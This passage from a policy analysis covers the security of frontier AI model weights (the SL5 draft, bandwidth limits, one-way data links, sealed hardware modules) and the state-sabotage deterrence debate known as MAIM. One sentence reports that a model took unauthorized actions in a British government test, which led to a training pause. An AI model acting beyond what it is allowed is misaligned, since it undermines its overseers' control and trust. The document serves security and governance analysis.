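The extra device also makes the link less reliable. Data gets through only when both devices work, so if each is down for 10 hours a year, the link is down for up to 20 hours. Spare devices would help, but the draft leaves open how to add them without creating a way to bypass the encryption.

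Traffic from a weight enclave that leaves a Red Zone must also travel through a protected conduit, a strong pipe with alarms that detect tampering. American rules for classified rooms require such a conduit only for unencrypted data, but the draft requires it for encrypted data too, which adds protection if the encryption turns out to be weak.

A company can install and guard such a conduit between neighboring buildings, but guarding one across 1,000 km would be extremely difficult. The draft leaves open whether any long link can be secure against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

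### What the limit does to training across sites

Weight enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network. Even without this rule, the limit on outbound data would nearly rule out networked training across multiple sites.

Even Google's low-communication method might need to send 167 gigabits per 20-second step, as estimated earlier. That requires a steady 8.3 gigabits per second, and a thief who controlled that link could steal the full weights in 32 minutes. If outbound data were limited to 1 megabit per second, sending the data for one step would take 46 hours. At that rate, sending corrections for the whole model, even at 4 bits each, would take 46 days, so a 90-day run would have time to send a full set only once.

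The draft requires encrypted drives for larger transfers. Drives are easier to control than a fast link because guards can count them and two people can sign for each one. The draft gives a speculative example of sites exchanging drives daily for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Sites can spend a long time generating attempts before they need to exchange anything.

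The same restriction applies to backups. A 14-terabyte checkpoint would take three and a half years to leave at 1 megabit per second, so an owner who follows the draft would have to send backups by courier too. Most developers can reasonably accept the extra risk of losing recent work, since they are much more likely to face spies than missiles, though a developer in the Gulf might decide differently.

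### A data center with one-way links

RAND's secure inference data center avoids much of this conflict because it only runs finished models.

The design relies on data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. A simple version is an optical fiber with only a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. Software can't reverse the flow because the hardware to send data back is missing. A site that answers questions needs separate paths for incoming requests and outgoing answers. An intruder who gets something in through the incoming path can't receive a reply through it, which rules out many ordinary hacking methods. The outgoing path can still leak data, so it needs its own checks and a limit on how fast data can leave.

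RAND would also divide the system into strictly separate parts and use formal methods for the most important components. Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification, so they don't help if the specification is wrong. They are practical only for fairly simple components, which is one reason to remove every feature the site can do without.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young outline a similar design in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They began with the losses a data center must avoid and worked back to the features it needs, a method borrowed from safety engineering. Their design resembles a factory, with fixed software, custom equipment, few people on site and strict control over what comes in. It would run intermittently and tolerate delays. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

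Customers who expect an instant answer at any hour would not accept such a service. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The technology exists, but its real cost and performance are still unknown, and RAND recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes.

### A sealed module for the weights

RAND's 2024 study called for a tamper-proof hardware module that would answer questions using a model's weights without ever releasing them. Banks already use a similar device, called a hardware security module, to protect encryption keys. It signs or decrypts messages with a key stored inside it but never reveals the key, and it can erase the key if someone tries to open the case.

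Weights are much harder than keys to seal inside a module because of their size. The module would have to enclose all of the roughly 25 accelerators that a trillion-parameter model needs, or join several smaller modules by encrypted links, and release tens of kilowatts of heat. Technicians couldn't easily open it to replace a broken part.

A working module would let a company run its model in an ordinary cloud data center without having to trust the staff there. But Gekker and colleagues list it as something engineers still have to design and build.

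| Design | What it allows | Main costs | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft | Training, research and internal use | Special buildings, vetted staff, slower code changes | An agreed bandwidth limit, suitable chips, outside certification |
| RAND's inference data center | Answers from a finished model | Custom equipment, delays, restricted updates | Training, a tested prototype |
| Weight module | Answers from a finished model in a less trusted building | New hardware, difficult repairs | A working version for frontier models |

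None of the three stops people from training an imitation on the model's answers.

### What developers have promised

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These documents describe how each company plans to manage risks, including theft, as its models improve. Most of the promises are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law.

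Some measures in the SL5 draft are already in use in a weaker form. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth around its weights and required two people to authorize access to them. Its security standard at the time didn't aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state operations directed specifically at the company.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that employees should have access to weights only while they need it. A dedicated team looks for unusual behavior and for access it can remove. Gekker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for confidential computing for its highest-risk models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed the technology. These steps are useful, but none of them amounts to SL5.

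The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer in its acknowledgments, but states that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Their inclusion shows that the companies are interested, but it doesn't show that they have agreed to build such a site.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic went further in November 2026 and postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to other projects, including alignment.

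*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Pauses earlier in the year did follow incidents. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving unauthorized actions by a model in a British government test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks.

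The November delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some time for security. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the quoted explanation, Amodei refers to a higher standard of security but doesn't name a security level or particular measures. Outsiders may be able to tell when training resumes, but they won't be able to infer from that how much safer the weights are.

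### What outsiders can check

Companies have good reason to keep security details private, since a full description would help attackers, but secrecy can also hide poor security. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief or site security manager would certify the building, though the draft leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

An independent inspector could check some measures without seeing any weights. Testing a bandwidth limiter's top speed is fairly easy, but confirming that data has no other way out of the site is harder, because the inspector has to account for every cable, drive and wireless device. Staff could also change the equipment after the inspector leaves, so the company would need repeated visits or permanent seals.

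Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could notice if the company ignored its own rules, but testing shielding or looking for hidden devices takes different expertise. Evaluators whom the company invites may also be less independent than inspectors with legal powers.

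Investors provide another, weaker check. Anthropic's stock began trading on November 19, Ortutay reports, and American law lets shareholders sue over seriously misleading statements. But shareholders generally sue after the damage is done, and a careful company can avoid the risk of a lawsuit by promising little.

Outsiders would also learn more if companies had to report attacks. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes making such reporting a condition of federal contracts. Gekker and colleagues' survey ranked security audits for AI companies seventh in importance. Several of the survey's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells such audits. That is a reason for some caution about the ranking, but the case for outside checks doesn't depend on it.

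### The cost to research

Many people in the industry worry that controls this strict would slow research too much. An engineer may want to run 20 small variations of a program in a day, each based on the result of the last. If every change needs a day of testing and approval, the same work takes almost three weeks. Thiergart, who favors SL5, said in 2025 that the strict separation of information in secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. US security clearances take too long, and companies depend on many foreign engineers who might not get them. Few engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert.

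The draft responds to some of these problems by replacing government clearances with private vetting and letting engineers work from a secure office in a city. Untested code can still run outside the weight enclaves, in confined environments on the isolated network, so only work that touches the protected weights needs full approval. This is a sensible compromise for experiments on smaller models, but it helps less when a frontier training run has a fault that someone needs to fix immediately.

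The private vetting may be too weak. The draft asks whether companies can stop a state's spies without government help, and notes that privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely employers can monitor staff.

Supporters also point out that companies don't have to accept these drawbacks yet. They can build suitable facilities and order suitable chips now, and apply the strictest rules only when a model is valuable enough. But six months is a long time to wait for full protection if models improve every few weeks. A company would have to decide to apply the rules before it had trained the model it wanted to protect.

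A rough calculation can estimate how much security must reduce the risk of theft to justify slower research. If security makes research 10% slower, a company loses 1.2 months of progress in a year. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a theft would erase a six-month lead, security protects the lead, on average, when it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. For a 12-month lead, the threshold is 10 points. These thresholds would be lower if the calculation included the harm a stolen model could do, and higher if the thief were short of chips.

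The same 10% slowdown looks much worse to a company two months ahead of an American rival, because it would lose more than half its lead within a year. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay, slightly longer than the delay a 10% slowdown would cause in a year, without any promise that its rivals would do the same. Few companies are likely to accept such a delay every year.

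## Sabotage as deterrence between states, and what governments take on

Security measures that slow a company's AI research also slow its country's progress, and a government that fears falling behind may try to slow its rival instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and that this threat could restrain them all. Critics doubt that the threat would work or fear that it would start a war. The dispute affects how strongly governments should protect computing sites, and whether they should provide protections that companies can't buy for themselves.

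### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal's name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such AI might invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that rivals would act before either could happen. They could interfere covertly with a training run, attack it openly through computer networks or, in the extreme, bomb the data centers. A state that expected this would have less reason to race to build superintelligence.

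The argument's main premises are that rivals will see the danger in time, that sabotage will work, and that escalation will stay limited. It is partly a forecast of how states will behave and partly advice to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several critics. It compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, because both aim to disable a project before it succeeds. Under MAIM, a state therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike or prove who carried one out, as it would under nuclear deterrence.

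### Seeing the danger in time

Satellites can find a large data center campus, but they can't show which model it trains or how capable that model is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss the advance that lets its rival dominate, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack. Suppose analysts assess a rival's program every month, and each assessment has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. Requiring stronger evidence would lower that chance but make a real warning more likely to come too late.

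The states also need some shared idea of what would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that no step in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. A developer can add chips and train slightly larger models without taking any step that seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the line be "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without people. They expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They report that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take days or weeks.

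Good spying may not be enough, because leaders also have to believe that superintelligence is possible. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. They might have accurate reports about an American project and still see no reason to act.

### Whether sabotage works

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy to disrupt because the largest data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block chip supplies for months or years. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

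The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to stop. Destroying a few sites might be enough to stop the largest training runs, but the five largest sites hold only about 13% of the world's AI computing capacity. If an attacker destroyed the top four, the largest remaining site would have slightly more than half the capacity of the current largest. The capacity of the largest site has recently doubled every seven months, so at that rate the attack would cause a setback of about six and a half months. The remaining site would still have about seven times the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger.

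Splitting a training run over several distant sites would make it harder to stop, although nobody has publicly shown that Google's low-communication training method works at frontier scale. Burying a site takes more than three years, so a rival would have plenty of time to notice the work and decide whether to attack before it was finished.

Stored weights would let a finished model survive an attack, but its owner could run fewer copies at once. That would matter in an intelligence recursion, which depends on a huge number of AI researchers working in parallel. Destroying 90% of the chips would leave enough to run only about a tenth as many of these researchers.

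Fast algorithmic progress shortens the delay that sabotage causes. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year, an attack that destroys half of a developer's chips sets it back by about a year. The setback shrinks to about a month if automated research halves the requirement every month. Sabotage would therefore delay a developer least when AI was improving fastest, which is when rivals would most want to use it. Repeated attacks could extend the delay, but each would risk a larger conflict.

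Covert sabotage might avoid that conflict, but it is a poor warning. Something already breaks several times an hour on the largest training runs, so engineers may blame a rival's interference on faulty hardware. The project would then slow down without its leaders learning that another state is prepared to stop it.

### Whether escalation stays bounded

MAIM's supporters want states to begin with mild interference and escalate only if the rival continues. Each step would show how seriously those states took the threat and leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections of data centers, ways to verify where chips are, and talks about acceptable conduct.

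The target could threaten to retaliate, however. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that deterrence can work without precise limits, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But those warnings are meant to prevent sabotage, so if they work, they weaken MAIM, which depends on states being willing to commit sabotage.

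Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), writing in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that even a believable threat may fail. A state that gives up its project loses it, just as it would in an attack, so it may as well continue. A simple model shows when this holds. Let V be the value of success, q the chance that sabotage stops the project, and C the extra harm from being attacked. If stopping voluntarily is worth zero, continuing pays on average when

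(1 − q)V > qC

Even if q is 80%, continuing is worthwhile when the attack does no extra harm, because the state still has a 20% chance of success. Continuing stops being worthwhile only when C is more than a quarter of V. The attacker can raise C by threatening wider destruction, but that makes war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful if the rival continues, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest kinds of research. They also say that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This reasonably answers critics who blame MAIM for the whole danger, but it doesn't show that an explicit threat reduces that danger. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's projects for signs of a breakthrough.

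For a case in which the United States leads and China responds, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The probability of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Raising each estimate by 10 percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by 10 points gives 15%. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and there are no past cases to test them against.

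Other critics question whether deterrence would be stable. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the proposal in its present form lacks the necessary conditions for stable deterrence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), also at MIRI, expect a sabotage regime to slow AI development and limit misuse, but they rate the risk of war as high. They prefer an international agreement to halt dangerous AI work.

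### What the 2026 strikes say about MAIM

The Gulf strikes showed that a state at war will bomb commercial data centers and can disable several at once. Data centers in Iran were hit too, according to DW's *Iran war highlights the vulnerabilities of AI data centers* (2026). But none of these attacks is known to have aimed to stop a bid for superintelligence. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes Iran's aims as hurting America's Gulf allies, imposing economic costs and using up the allies' air defenses.

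The strikes are also mixed evidence on deterrence. Soliman argues that Iran wanted to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans and failed. The UAE has continued its project but is considering splitting it up and moving parts underground. So far, the threat seems to have influenced the project's design more than the decision to build it, and those changes would make sabotage harder.

Ukraine's strikes on Yandex come closer to MAIM in one respect, because they hit AI training computers inside a nuclear-armed state and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries had been at war for years, and Yandex was far from the frontier of AI development. An attack on a leading AI project in peacetime could provoke a very different response.

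### Whether stronger sites make attack more likely

Supporters of MAIM worry that hardening would be destabilizing. If one state started moving its frontier AI underground, a rival might attack before the move was complete. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that both would stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy hardening, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as evidence of hostile intent.

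Better cybersecurity could have a similar effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security could also make theft harder, and a rival that can steal a leading model may feel less need to destroy the project, though it would still need enough chips to use the model. Delaney therefore lists avoiding SL5 security among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favor.

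Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Neither superpower could expect to destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons in a first strike, so neither had much reason to try. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI computing, and both countries to promise not to attack each other's projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor a more resilient AI industry as a way to deter conflict. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option in which the United States hardens its sites, conceals its progress and threatens massive retaliation. They acknowledge that this would be risky.

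Both sides can cite the Cold War because the superpowers limited defenses against missiles while protecting the missiles themselves. Keeping a frontier data center vulnerable may prevent war if the center is like a missile defense, in that it would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation. If it is like any other valuable industry, leaving it vulnerable mainly invites theft and coercion. Which comparison fits depends on whether superintelligence would give one country a sudden, overwhelming advantage. Mazarr expects gradual and uneven progress, while Hendrycks and Khoja think a small lead could grow quickly.

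Some protection is compatible with either view. Barnett and Scher say a stable sabotage regime needs enough security to stop theft by criminals and terrorists, but not enough to keep out rival states. That suggests roughly SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale. Deliberately keeping security at that level would be hard, because a weakness left open to reassure one state is also open to others it was not meant for. Fire protection, guards and backup power are easier to justify, since they prevent ordinary losses and would do little to stop an air strike.

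### Building far from cities

Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose building these data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. The distance from users would matter little for training.

Moving a campus to reduce deaths from an attack may make an attacker more willing to strike. If the move cuts the likely deaths from 200 to 20, expected deaths fall unless an attack becomes more than ten times as likely. The wider effects are harder to estimate, because a strike that kills nobody at the site could still cut power to a distant city or start a war. The choice of site also doesn't settle whether the rival was justified in attacking.

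### What companies can't buy

A company can pay for walls, guards and encryption, but it can't impose sanctions on a foreign state or legally shoot down a missile. It has little access to secret intelligence and can't grant government security clearances. The table shows how companies and governments divide some of these tasks.

| Protection | What the company can do | What needs a government | Position in 2026 |
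|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Preserve evidence and report attacks | Sanctions, diplomacy, military threats | No clear US commitments specific to AI |
| Air defense | Detect drones, strengthen buildings | Missile defense, authority to stop drones | More US police can qualify to stop drones; the UAE is considering interceptors |
| Intelligence | Monitor its own network | Secret warnings, counterintelligence | Experts still want dedicated channels |
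| Staff vetting | Commercial background checks | Intelligence records, clearances | Experts want government-supported checks |
| Electricity | Batteries, generators, spare transformers | Binding rules for the grid | US regulator ordered standards for large data centers |

Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three years with private money. They expect SL5 to take at least five years and require active help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force aims to make that level available sooner, by 2028 or 2029. Since companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, governments could share the cost of security, promise to buy services from secure sites, or require every company to meet the same standard.

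The US government already depends on the companies it might have to protect. Kahn reports that the Pentagon's cloud program uses the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. According to RUSI, the $9 billion contract covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. This gives the government more reason to defend their data centers, but also makes them more attractive targets for an enemy. A doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech argues that the 2026 strikes are forcing countries to recognize data centers as targets even when they don't directly support military operations.

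A national security memorandum in October 2024 made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign spies, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the country to keep its lead. These goals are broad, and Gekker and colleagues find no clear commitment to protect privately owned AI systems and no stated consequences for attacking them. No office is responsible for producing such a policy. Secret commitments may exist, but they can't deter rivals who don't know about them. In mid-2026, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) and the advocacy group ARI (2026) were still calling for new federal measures. Some allied and American agencies have acted on older problems that also affect AI, including cable damage, drones and grid failures.

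### The expert priority ranking

Gekker and colleagues ran an exercise in which experts ranked a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important of 68 possible AI security projects. The strategy would set out how the United States might respond to the theft or sabotage of its AI, in a detailed internal plan and a vaguer public statement. It is almost the reverse of MAIM, because it aims to stop foreign states from sabotaging American projects. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge the risk that calling a data center a strategic asset may draw attention to its value and weaknesses.

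The researchers began with five interviews and a list of about 60 projects. They held a workshop with seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so one rating of 5 counted as much as ten ratings of 4. Deterrence scored 46.89, barely ahead of sharing intelligence with AI companies, which scored 46.75.

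Participants could leave ratings blank. Given the conversion, an average of 46.89 is possible only if nine people rated deterrence and four gave it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. If one of the four who gave it a 5 had chosen 4 instead, deterrence's score would have dropped to 36.89 and its rank from first to seventh. The exercise is reasonable evidence that these experts considered deterrence important, but very weak evidence that it matters more than the few projects ranked just below it.

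Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. The researchers combined these estimates with the importance scores and the number of existing efforts to measure cost-effectiveness. Deterrence scored 0.18, while a shared library of AI security resources scored 2.29. Experts rated the library much less important, but a small team could start it without waiting for several government departments to agree.

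Irregular, the security company that employs three of the authors, helped design the exercise. Two of the three co-founded Irregular and own shares in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave independent reviewers these disclosures and asked them to look for bias. The conflicts cast little doubt on the ranking of deterrence, because neither company sells deterrence.
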